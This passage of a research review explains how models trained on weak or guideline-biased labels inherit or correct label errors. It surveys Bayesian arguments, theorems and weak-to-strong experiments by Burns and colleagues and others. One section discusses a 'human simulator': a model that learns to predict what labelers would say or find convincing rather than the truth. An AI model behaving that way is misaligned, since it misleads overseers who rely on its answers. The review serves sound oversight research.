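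A head start offsets a fixed number of disputed labels, however large the dataset is. With a 20-bit head start and 10% random error, the truth stays ahead with up to six disputed labels, whether the dataset has 300 labels or a million. The share of disputed labels that a developer can tolerate therefore shrinks as the dataset grows. Christiano and colleagues call this tolerance a margin of error and consider a case in which a dataset of a billion examples must not contain a single mistake.

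Real datasets can be large enough to outweigh a strong prior in favor of the truth. WebGPT's labelers produced about 21,500 comparisons and agreed with each other 73% of the time, the rate expected if each made random errors on about 16% of items. If one comparison in 50 were disputed because of a shortcut, those 430 comparisons would shift the odds towards the rule by about 700 bits, at an average of 1.6 bits each.

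The calculation leaves out much of what happens in real training. A neural network adjusts its parameters gradually and may end up following the rule on only some disputed answers. It may also be unable to represent the rule without making mistakes elsewhere. Several theorems formalize this possibility. The 20 bits are also an assumption, since developers can't directly measure a model's starting odds.

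### Could noise protect the truth?

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes a hopeful scenario that depends on noisy data. A model pretrained to predict the world may already have a simple internal representation of human values. When developers then train it on rough data about what people want, it could score well by using that representation to predict the labels. If the data are noisy enough, it may never learn to model the data-collection process instead, even though doing so would score even better.

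The data would have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how people collected them, and Wentworth warns that there may be no data that meet both conditions. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems ends up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, he gives only a 10% to 20% chance that this path leads to an aligned system.

In the citation example, a developer who stopped after 300 labels would typically have a learner that still favored the truth. But the developer would have little reason to stop there, because the learner's score on test labels made under the same guideline would rise when it switched to the rule.

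### Pretraining also teaches what people say

Pretraining may not make the truth easier to learn than the labeler's judgments. The text that language models learn from is full of human judgments, including mistaken ones, and of remarks about what people find convincing. Predicting this text well involves learning what people would say, whether or not it is true.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a version of this problem. An AI that predicts the world already needs a good model of human behavior, and the part of it that answers questions could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if developers train both parts together. In an earlier post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano looked for ways to remove the learning process's strong bias towards predicting human answers. In the 2021 report, he and his colleagues also argue that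 a human simulator could be simpler than an honest model even if it had to learn about people from scratch.

This could greatly change how many disputed labels it takes for the learner to follow the rule. If the starting odds favor the truth by 5 bits instead of 20, two disputed labels are enough to outweigh them. If the starting odds favor the rule, the learner will follow it without seeing any disputed labels.

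Whether a stronger model learns the truth or the shortcut probably depends on the shortcut. Many people trust an answer more when it cites a source, so a pretrained model could associate citations with accuracy before it sees any labels. Without the ACE rule, few people would place Monica Lewinsky in the capital she was getting away from, so a model would probably have to learn that rule from the labels. Pretraining may therefore protect better against odd rules than against rules that match common human habits.

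### Why a strong student might not imitate a weak one

Demski argues that a student may be unable to match its supervisor's labels even if it tries, in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper by Burns and colleagues. The post starts from the natural assumption that a strong model can consider every hypothesis that a weak model can, and more. Under that assumption, Bayesian learning with enough labels should lead the strong model to imitate the weak one.

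Demski replies that the weak model's behavior may be a mixture of hypotheses, and that the strong model may have no single hypothesis that matches it. Suppose the weak model gives equal probability to a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. If it picks between them at random for each label, the labels will look like flips of a fair coin. The strong model could have both of those hypotheses and still have none for a fair coin. To guarantee that it could imitate the weak model, it would have to be much stronger, just as a computer has to be much more powerful than an old game console to emulate it faithfully.

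A reader objected that the weak model expects either all heads or all tails, never an irregular series, so it seems unfair to demand that the student learn a fair coin. Demski's notes contain a partial answer. In practice, a weak model generates many separate samples as training data, and the separate draws represent those samples.

The objection still matters for annotation guidelines. When labelers all follow one rule, a single simple hypothesis describes what they do, as with the coin that always lands heads. Demski's argument gives some reassurance when a supervisor's errors come from a complicated mixture of causes, but very little when they come from a shortcut.

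The post also compares a strong student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected book would have taught. Demski finds this explanation incomplete because the reader might treat typos as random noise and reproduce a similar error rate. A guideline shortcut is also more like a false statement that the book repeats in grammatical sentences, which this reader could still learn.

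Demski doesn't expect the protection to last. As the student gets stronger and the labels accumulate, it should eventually learn its supervisor's errors. This would happen sooner if the student had seen many of the supervisor's outputs during pretraining. Published guidelines and the datasets made with them could plausibly have the same effect.

As a remedy, Demski proposes treating labels as weak evidence. Each label would shift the odds by a limited amount, and later labels would count for less and less, so that the labels' total influence stayed below a fixed cap. Without that cap, the student would still learn to imitate the labeler, only more slowly.

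In the citation example, suppose each disputed label counted half as much as the one before. Together they could never supply more than about 6.3 bits, so a student that began 20 bits in favor of the truth would never switch to the rule. But a student that began 20 bits in favor of the rule would keep following it too, however many correct labels it saw on disputed answers. Demski admits that the formal details are unfinished and sees no reason to expect the proposal to help with superhuman performance or with cases unlike the training data.

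## Mathematical results on which label errors a student inherits

Demski's argument relies on a student that can't reproduce its supervisor's behavior. Several mathematical results make this idea precise for simple models. A student copies the label errors it can represent and filters out the rest, so the damage from a guideline depends on both the guideline and the student.

### Errors the student can and cannot represent

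Suppose labelers give each answer a numerical score. Let f be the function that gives the score each answer deserves, and e the function that gives the error the guideline adds, so the labels are f + e. We can picture each function as an arrow whose squared length is the function's average squared value. Two arrows are perpendicular if the product of their functions averages to zero. For functions with a mean of zero, this means they are uncorrelated.

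A linear student computes its scores by adding up a fixed set of features, each with an adjustable weight. The functions it can reach by changing the weights form a flat space, S. Both f and e can be split into a part inside S and a part perpendicular to it:

labels = (f inside S + e inside S) + (f outside S + e outside S)

With unlimited labels, a student that minimizes the squared difference from them learns the closest function in S, which is the first bracket. Subtracting f gives the student's error:

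student − f = e inside S − f outside S

These two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up:

squared error = |f outside S|² + |e inside S|²

The first term is the part of the truth that the student is too limited to learn, and the second is the label error it inherits. The part of e outside S does not appear in either term. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive this identity for any mixture of supervisors.

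An example uses three perpendicular features of length 1. Feature a could be whether an answer addresses the question, b whether its claims are correct, and c whether it cites a source, adjusted to remove any correlation with a and b. The deserved score is f = 2a + b, and the guideline adds a citation bonus, e = 1.5c. The labels are f + e = 2a + b + 1.5c, with a squared error of 2.25.

| Student's features | What it learns | Squared difference from labels | Squared error against the truth |
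|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2a | 3.25 | 1 |
| a, b | 2a + b | 2.25 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 2a + b + 1.5c | 0 | 2.25 |
| a, c | 2a + 1.5c | 1 | 3.25 |

In the first three rows, error falls and then rises as the student's capacity grows. The student with a and b makes no errors, even though its labels contain some. Adding c lets the student match the labels perfectly, so it reproduces all their errors. A developer who tested these students on the guideline's labels would see only steady improvement.

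The pattern depends on the order in which students gain features as they get larger. A citation is easier to detect than a false claim, so students may well gain c before b. In that order, the error goes from 1 to 3.25 to 2.25, and the smallest of the three students has the lowest error.

Any student with enough labels filters out random errors, because no function of the input represents them. The errors caused by a guideline shortcut, however, are about as easy to represent as errors can be.

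The example also assumes that labelers still consider accuracy. If citations replace accuracy entirely, the labels are 2a + 1.5c and their error is 1.5c − b. A student with a and b learns only 2a, for an error of 1, and a student with all three features has an error of 3.25. Adding capacity can't recover b, because the labels don't depend on it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Strong Model?*. If a supervisor can't represent part of the truth that the student could have learned, the student keeps a bias however many of the supervisor's labels it trains on.

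### Disagreeing with the labels can be a good sign

An earlier theorem, by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, covers a broader class of students. It requires that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. If this set also contains the truth, then:

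student's error ≤ labels' error − student's squared difference from the labels

Charikar and colleagues call the last term the misfit. The inequality follows from the geometry of a triangle with corners at the truth, the labels and the student. By convexity, the student could also reach points slightly further along the side from its own corner to the truth. None of these points can be closer to the labels, because the student is already as close to them as it can get. The angle at the student's corner must therefore be at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

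A student that fits the labels as well as it can and still differs from them by 2.25, like the student with features a and b, must therefore be at least 2.25 better than they are. This guarantee requires that the student can represent the truth. The student with only a cannot, and it improves on the labels by just 1.25 despite differing from them by 3.25. For a guideline shortcut, the theorem is mostly a warning, because a student that can represent the rule will fit the labels exactly and so won't improve on them.

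The gain matched the misfit almost exactly in simulations with small neural networks and on three datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility, where a model pretrained on molecules learned from much smaller models. On one of these datasets, the team used the theorem to choose among eight students trained by different supervisors, picking the one with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. That student's true error was 1.07, while the others' errors ranged from 1.12 to 1.24.

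In this theory, the stronger model is the one with the better representation, whatever its size. In another simulation by Charikar and colleagues, an eight-layer network usually improved on the labels of a two-layer one. But when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the larger network did worse than its supervisor, because it had too little data to learn good features and the smaller network had learned better ones.

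A supervisor's accuracy is a poor predictor of how accurate its student will be. For the student with features a, b and c, the guideline has an error of 1.5c, which is a squared error of 2.25. Careless labelers have an error of 3d, which is a squared error of 9, where d is a perpendicular feature that the student lacks. The student inherits all of the guideline's error but none of the labelers' error, so it is more accurate when it learns from the careless labelers.

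Li and Cai prove that the sizes of supervisors' errors and the correlations between those errors generally don't determine the student's error. In simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 in one group of supervisors with structured errors. A detailed guideline could therefore make labels more accurate but the student worse, if it replaces scattered mistakes with a few that are easy to learn.

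### When a student corrects a coarse rule

The identity assumes that a student either can or can't represent a rule. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a less clear-cut case, in which a student could copy the rule only by making mistakes elsewhere. Its example, which is close to a guideline shortcut, is the task of deciding whether a movie review is positive. The rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and gives other reviews no label.

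One possible student adds up a weight for each word. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. With these weights, it fits the labels perfectly but learns only the rule. Another student is built on SentenceBERT, a 2019 model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The rule is harder for this student to copy because reviews with similar meanings have similar numbers, whichever of the two words they contain.

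Lang and colleagues turn this intuition into two conditions. The student must be *robust*, which means that it usually gives the same label to a review and its paraphrases. The data must also *expand*, which roughly means that many of the wrongly labeled reviews have paraphrases with correct labels. A robust student that copies a wrong label will then also get the correctly labeled paraphrases wrong, which worsens its fit to the labels. If α is the rule's error rate and c measures the expansion, the bound is:

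student's error ≤ disagreement with labels + α × (1 − 1.5c) + penalty for lack of robustness

Without expansion, c is 0, and under the bound the student could make all of the rule's mistakes plus its own. Ignoring the penalty, the bound guarantees that the student improves on the rule if its disagreement with the labels is below 1.5 × c × α.

The team tested this on IMDb movie reviews. They trained a simple classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings and used language models to write the paraphrases. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

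| Reviews containing the words | Rule's error | Expansion (c) | Disagreement needed for a guarantee | Actual disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 11% | 0.85 | below 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 33% | 0.50 | below 25% | 29% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. Both outcomes fit the theory. On reviews that the rule didn't cover, the student's error rate was 16% for negative ones and 29% for positive ones, so it had learned something about sentiment beyond the two words. This was a small test, with one rule on one dataset, and the expansion figures are estimates from a search that could have missed worse cases.

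The same reasoning suggests when a student might correct the citation rule. The rule marks a false answer with a citation as accurate, but the same answer without the citation gets the correct label, "inaccurate". A student that gives both versions the same label has to contradict one of these labels. If there are enough correctly labeled versions, it will fit the data best by labeling both inaccurate.

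But training doesn't force a student to judge them alike. Lang and colleagues kept SentenceBERT fixed and trained only the classifier on top. If developers trained the whole model, it could learn to treat the citation as important, and there would no longer be a penalty for copying the rule.

### How the amount of training matters

The identity describes a student that has unlimited labels and trains until it can't fit them any better, but most training stops earlier. Wu and colleagues analyze a linear student that adjusts its weights a little after each example. It learns first along the directions in which its features vary most. It inherits the supervisor's error in full along the directions it has already learned, but only a small fraction of the error along the rest.

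A simplified calculation shows what this means for the citation bonus. Suppose a student with all three features starts from zero, and each training step closes half of the remaining gap to the labels along a. In one scenario, each step also closes 20% of the remaining gap along b (accuracy) and 5% along c (citations). In the other, each step closes 5% along b and 20% along c. The table gives the squared error against the truth.

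| Training steps | Accuracy learned faster than the rule | Rule learned faster than accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.62 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 2.33 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 2.26 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Both students end up with the full error of the labels. If the student learns accuracy faster, stopping after five steps avoids 90% of that error. If it learns the rule faster, even the best stopping point avoids only about 40%, and by then the student has learned little about accuracy. Which feature a network learns first is also central to research on spurious correlations, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general.

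A pretrained model may not start from zero. If it scored answers correctly before seeing any labels, every step of this training would make it worse.

Wu and colleagues also estimate how many weak labels a student should train on when its supervisor's errors come only from the supervisor's own limited training. The best number grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of true labels the supervisor learned from.

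Nonlinear students can follow a similar course. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study a two-layer network trained on a linear model's labels. Their artificial inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with irrelevant noise. The linear supervisor learns only the easy signals, so its labels are no better than chance on inputs with only hard ones. But it correctly labels inputs with both kinds, and from these the student can learn the hard signals too. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, at some early point in training the student gives the true label for every training example, including those its supervisor mislabeled. In their simulations, further training undid this improvement, though they do not prove that it must.

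The number of labels also mattered in these simulations. With 75 labels, the student memorized them and did about as well as the supervisor, which was 85.1% accurate. With 2,000, it did better, even when trained to the end. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training and then declined.

In a test with real images, the student had to tell whether pairs of handwritten digits were both even or both odd. To create hard signals, the team dimmed the digits from 4 to 9 almost to black.

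| Number of weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain peaks at an intermediate number of labels, but the differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs. The supervisor's mistakes in the theoretical setup also depend on background noise, which a network learns slowly when data are abundant. A citation is much easier to notice than this noise, so the period in which the student is right and its labels are wrong would probably be shorter, if it occurred at all.

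Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find that an intermediate number of labels can be best even without early stopping. In their first model, the student and the supervisor are linear models of the same size, both trained to the end. If the student gets at least as many labels as it has weights, it reproduces the supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, it keeps only part of what the supervisor learned, but it can keep a larger share of the truth than of the error, because it learns most about the directions in which inputs vary most. With too few labels, the student can lose too much of the truth to benefit.

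In their second model, the student has more features than its supervisor. When labels are scarcer than features, the student outperforms the supervisor only within a limited range of label counts. When features are scarcer than labels, extra labels do no harm, but the student needs a minimum number of features to outperform the supervisor. When both are plentiful, it copies the supervisor exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage. Burns and colleagues also found that overtraining reduced accuracy on some tasks.

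More data doesn't always lead a student to copy its supervisor's errors. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies students trained with a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely they fit the labels. If developers choose the penalty and the number of features well, the student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's as the datasets grow. In some cases it falls towards zero even though the supervisor's doesn't. This advantage disappears if the supervisor is optimally tuned too.

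In this last study, the supervisor's errors come from noisy data and a poorly chosen size or weight penalty, and a student with better settings can avoid them. A guideline's error is instead a fixed function of the input, and a penalty on large weights does little to suppress a rule that needs only one small weight.

### Weak labels do not guarantee the truth

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show that a student generally doesn't learn the truth, however many weak labels it gets, in a setting meant to resemble a pretrained language model. They treat the model as a mixture of "concepts", each a different way of answering. Good training would change how often the model uses each concept without changing the concepts themselves. The weak labels use the concepts in the right proportions but are biased within each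 one.

Training on these weak labels, alone or together with the model's original data, leaves an error that doesn't vanish as the datasets grow. Because the original data have the wrong mixture and the weak labels have the wrong answers, training on both generally gives a compromise between the two biases.

Somerstep and colleagues also analyze a popular alternative called label refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the weakly labeled examples, infers the task, and writes new labels itself. This removes errors that the strong model wouldn't make, but it fails if the model sometimes infers the wrong concept. Suppose that, after reading examples from the citation guideline, a model infers 80% of the time that it should judge accuracy and 20% of the time that it should look for citations. A fifth of its new labels will then follow the citation rule, however many it writes.

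The team describes a procedure that converges to the truth using deconvolution, which means working backwards from a mixture to its components. They present it as proof that current methods can be improved, but warn that it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

### What a few clean labels add

A developer who knew which errors a student would inherit could choose a better supervisor or stop training earlier, but the labels don't contain this information. In the earlier example, a student with features a and b learns 2a + b from the labels 2a + b + 1.5c.

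| | Truth | Error in the labels | Labels' squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations don't matter | 2a + b | 1.5c | 2.25 | 0 |
| Citations matter, b doesn't | 2a + 1.5c | b | 1 | 3.25 |

Two cases can have the same inputs, labels and student, yet the student is better than its labels in one and worse in the other. Unlabeled data cannot distinguish them. Li and Cai prove this for a pair of supervisors who disagree. Any method for deciding whether the student beats its supervisor will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, even with unlimited unlabeled data and any number of trial students.

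Comparing supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not an error they share, such as one from a rule that all of them follow.

Clean labels, which record the truth itself, can supply the missing information. In the example, a developer needs to know only the average product of the true score and c, which is 0 if citations don't matter and 1.5 if they do. Fifty clean labels are usually far too few to train a student from scratch, but if each feature is randomly +1 or −1, they give an estimate of this average with a standard error of about 0.3, which is precise enough to tell the two cases apart.

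The number of clean labels needed to choose between supervisors depends mainly on how many supervisors there are, and not on how many features the student has. With m supervisors, n clean labels and true scores between −1 and 1, the best mixture can be estimated so that:

expected excess squared error ≤ (m − 1) / n

For five supervisors and 100 clean labels, this is 0.04. But the excess is relative to the best mixture of the available supervisors, so using clean labels this way can't remove an error that all the supervisors share. Developers could still use the clean labels to detect that error, then train on those labels directly or correct the guideline. Li and Cai find that combining weak supervisors with clean labels beats using clean labels alone when there are few clean labels relative to the task's complexity and some mixture of supervisors is already good.

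A random sample of clean labels can also miss rare cases. If 2% of answers are disputed, a random sample of 100 contains two of them on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Searching for disputed answers directly would be more efficient. Someone who has read the guideline can guess where its rules fail, and could ask experts to check answers that look false but have citations, as well as plausible answers that lack them.

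### From linear models to language models

Most of these theorems are about linear students and squared error, and most of the tests use artificial data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the link between misfit and gain to classification with cross-entropy loss, which language models commonly use. Realistic sets of neural networks aren't convex, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju consider weighted averages of several strong models instead. The result then includes an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

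Wu and colleagues defend linear models as an approximation for fine-tuning. In theory, very wide neural networks train like linear models with fixed features, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that fine-tuning language models is roughly similar. The approximation should work best when training changes the model only slightly. Long training on many labels can change the features, which is also when copying is most likely. Li and Cai's results are further limited because they don't hold if developers adjust the training settings separately for each set of labels.

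Any current language model can detect a citation, and can represent most other rules that a labeler can apply in seconds just as easily. The identity therefore predicts that a model trained long enough on a guideline's labels will copy the guideline's errors. Only limited training, features that make the truth quicker to learn than the rule, or robustness of the kind that Lang and colleagues describe can protect against this. Better pretraining could strengthen the last two protections, while more labels from the same guideline would weaken the first.

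The theorems also measure errors in scores, whereas many judges give verdicts. Suppose an answer counts as good when its score is above zero, and each feature in the citation example is randomly +1 or −1. The student that learns accuracy faster than the rule has a squared error of 0.93 after 20 steps, but all its verdicts are correct because the citation bonus isn't yet large enough to change any. After 50 steps, a quarter of its verdicts are wrong. An experiment that tracked only verdicts would show no copying at first and then a sudden jump, although the student had been learning the rule from the first step.

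## Experiments with weak models supervising strong ones

The theorems predict that a student trained for long enough will copy any error it can easily represent. To see what real language models do, researchers train a larger model on labels from a small one. They choose tasks with known answers, so they can check which labels are wrong and what the larger model does on those items.

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the main experiments. Two of their results seem to conflict. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, but students much larger than their supervisors became less accurate as training on the labels went on.

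### The design

For each pairing of a small and a large model, the experiment had four steps:

1. Train the small model on true labels for half of the training data. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half. These are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
3. Train the large model, the student, on the weak labels.
4. Train a second copy of the large model on true labels to find the ceiling.

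The team then tested the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on new items with true labels. They used the results to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model that the student closed.

All the models came from the 2023 GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained before the experiments. On 22 language benchmarks, on topics such as sentiment, science and ethics, they had to choose between two labels. On chess puzzles, they had to name the best move. For reward modeling, they had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred. The data for this task was also used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

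### Results by task

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
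| ChatGPT reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low |

In chess, the accuracy of students trained on correct labels kept rising with model size, while the accuracy of students trained on weak labels leveled off. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. The models' pretraining data included chess games, and training on weak labels made them worse at using what they had learned.

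In chess, Burns and colleagues improved PGR by having the supervisor train a slightly larger model, which then labeled data for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. The improvement was greatest for the largest students. The same method helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modeling.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their supervisors. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have repeated some errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of items and its student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student agrees on every item the supervisor got right, the remaining 10% of items must be ones the supervisor got wrong, so the student repeats at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

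Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, and the drop was largest on items where the supervisor was wrong. The team found this surprising because a larger model has more capacity to imitate. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. Earlier research had also found that models have difficulty reproducing each other's predictions even when they have enough capacity.

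The decline doesn't prove that weak labels harm larger students less. As in the citation example, any mistake on an item the supervisor got wrong counts as copying when there are only two labels. Larger models get more items right, so their error agreement would fall even if the labels influenced them just as much. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. The supervisor is right on 60 of 100 items, and every other model is right on those 60 and some of the remaining 40.

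| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 70% | 92% |
| PGR | 20% | 50% |
| Student's accuracy | 62% | 76% |
| Student's error agreement | 95% | 60% |
| Error agreement of the ceiling model | 75% | 20% |
| Difference caused by the weak labels | 20 points | 40 points |

As in the language experiments, the larger student has a higher performance gap recovered (PGR) and repeats far fewer of the errors in the weak labels. But the weak labels cause twice as many of its errors as of the smaller student's, because it would have avoided most of them if trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues compared error agreement across students of different sizes but not with ceiling models, so their results don't show whether this difference grew or shrank.

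Chess gives a partial check because a student can reject the supervisor's wrong move and still choose a different wrong move. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors in chess too. But with the smallest supervisors, accuracy stayed about flat as students got larger, so the additional disagreements can't all have been improvements.

Goel and colleagues did use ceiling models as a control, but their students were all similar in size. Their results are more informative about which supervisors a student can improve on. They measured how much more the mistakes of a supervisor and an untrained student overlapped than would be expected by chance, given the two models' accuracies. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the student gained more from training when the overlap was smaller (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this relationship reflects differences in accuracy between the two models,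 and the correlation was −0.35 with those held constant.

Students also learned some things from their supervisors that the ceiling model had not learned from true labels. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. So a supervisor that is weaker overall can still be useful if it has different strengths.

Such differences may be getting rarer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. A strong student may therefore reproduce the errors of a fairly strong supervisor more easily than those of a very weak one.

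### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues also tracked accuracy during training. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, accuracy typically rose throughout. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had seen all the training data once.

Ordinary overfitting happens when a model memorizes particular training examples, usually after seeing them many times. These students saw each example at most once before their accuracy fell. They were learning a pattern in their supervisor's errors that also applied to new items.

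A larger student can lose accuracy this way and still copy fewer errors than a smaller one. The loss of accuracy appears when a single student is followed through training, while the difference in copied errors appears when students of different sizes are compared after similar training. A larger student learns more about the task in pretraining, so its accuracy reaches a higher peak. More training on weak labels then moves its accuracy towards its supervisor's, but it may still end well above the smaller student's. A student close in size to its supervisor has learned little that the supervisor hasn't, so it has little accuracy to lose by copying the supervisor.

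The first labels are useful even when many are wrong, because they show the student which task to do. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes the rest of the process in the same Bayesian terms as the earlier calculation with the citation rule. In this account, the truth starts out more probable, and the labels gradually reduce its advantage.

Other studies find that longer training leads to more copying. In *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), students from two older model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, moved closer to their supervisor in both accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) when trained for additional passes through the data. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report significant overfitting to wrong labels in mathematics and attribute it to strong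 models' ability to fit their training data.

A student model that repeats its weak supervisor's errors may still have learned something about the truth. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe trained with true labels was 72% accurate on the original pretrained models and 78% accurate after those models had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82% accuracy. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answer easier to extract, although the students' own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's. Developers with some true labels could use such a probe to correct a model after training.

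### Stopping early

If accuracy peaks partway through training, developers could stop at the peak. Burns and colleagues estimated the benefit by using true labels to find the best stopping point. Stopping there instead of training to the end raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks and about 5 in reward modeling.

A developer who has only weak labels can't directly find the best point to stop training. They can instead stop when the student agrees most with held-out weak labels, but on the language benchmarks this achieved only about a third of the possible benefit. It could work even less well with labels from a guideline, because the held-out labels would follow the same rule as the training labels.

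The team also tried several ways of making imitation harder. Training students to give paraphrases the same label didn't help on the few benchmarks they tested, although the theory by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan favors students that do this. Limiting changes to the model's weights didn't help either. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students imitate them less, especially early in training, but didn't make the students more accurate in the end. This is mild evidence against relying on noise to get students to learn the truth, as in Wentworth's hopeful scenario.

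These were preliminary tests, and Burns and colleagues didn't tune each method carefully. They also note that such limits could be more useful when a student can fit its labels well. A student learning from a clear guideline rule can do this.

### Letting the student overrule its labels

The most successful method on the language benchmarks was an additional term in the training objective, called a *confidence loss*. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label disagrees. Mathematically, it's equivalent to replacing each weak label with a mixture:

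training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current verdict

Each quantity is a probability between 0 and 1, except the verdict, which is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being accurate, but the student leans towards "inaccurate", so its verdict is 0. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so training pushes the student towards "inaccurate" even though the supervisor's label favours "accurate".

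The value of α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student can learn the task from the labels before its own predictions can override them. The method also sets the classification threshold so that half of the items in each batch get each label. This suits the benchmarks, which the team had balanced, but the threshold would need adjusting for unbalanced data.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by reducing the student's agreement with the supervisor's errors. In a few cases, students behaved like the truth-tracking judge in the first section, agreeing with the truth more often than with their training labels. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

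The confidence loss reinforces the predictions the student already tends to make. This helps when pretraining has made those predictions more accurate than the labels. If pretraining has instead led the student to associate citations with answers that are usually accurate, the loss would reinforce that association.

### Deciding which labels to trust

Another approach is to remove labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when the supervisor was about 60% accurate, but not when it was 70% to 80% accurate.

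In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a supervisor's label is correct, using the supervisor's internal activity as it finishes its answer. The network learns from a dataset with true labels, then scores the supervisor's labels on other datasets. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

A supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters answered 52.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but 98% of the labels selected this way were correct. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks for the largest student in each of two model families.

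| | OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on true labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Trusted labels worked almost as well as true ones for both students. They were much better than random weak labels for OLMo2, but Qwen3 came within a point of the ceiling even with random ones. The advantage was also small in mathematics, where an 8-billion-parameter student scored 26.6% with trusted labels, 26.0% with random ones and 27.4% with true ones.

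These figures also show a problem with using PGR for recent models. Before any training, the OLMo2 student was already 81% of the way from its supervisor's accuracy to the ceiling. A student could therefore have a high PGR after learning very little from the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring progress from the untrained student's accuracy. By that measure, the OLMo2 student made 12% of the possible improvement with random weak labels and 96% with trusted ones.

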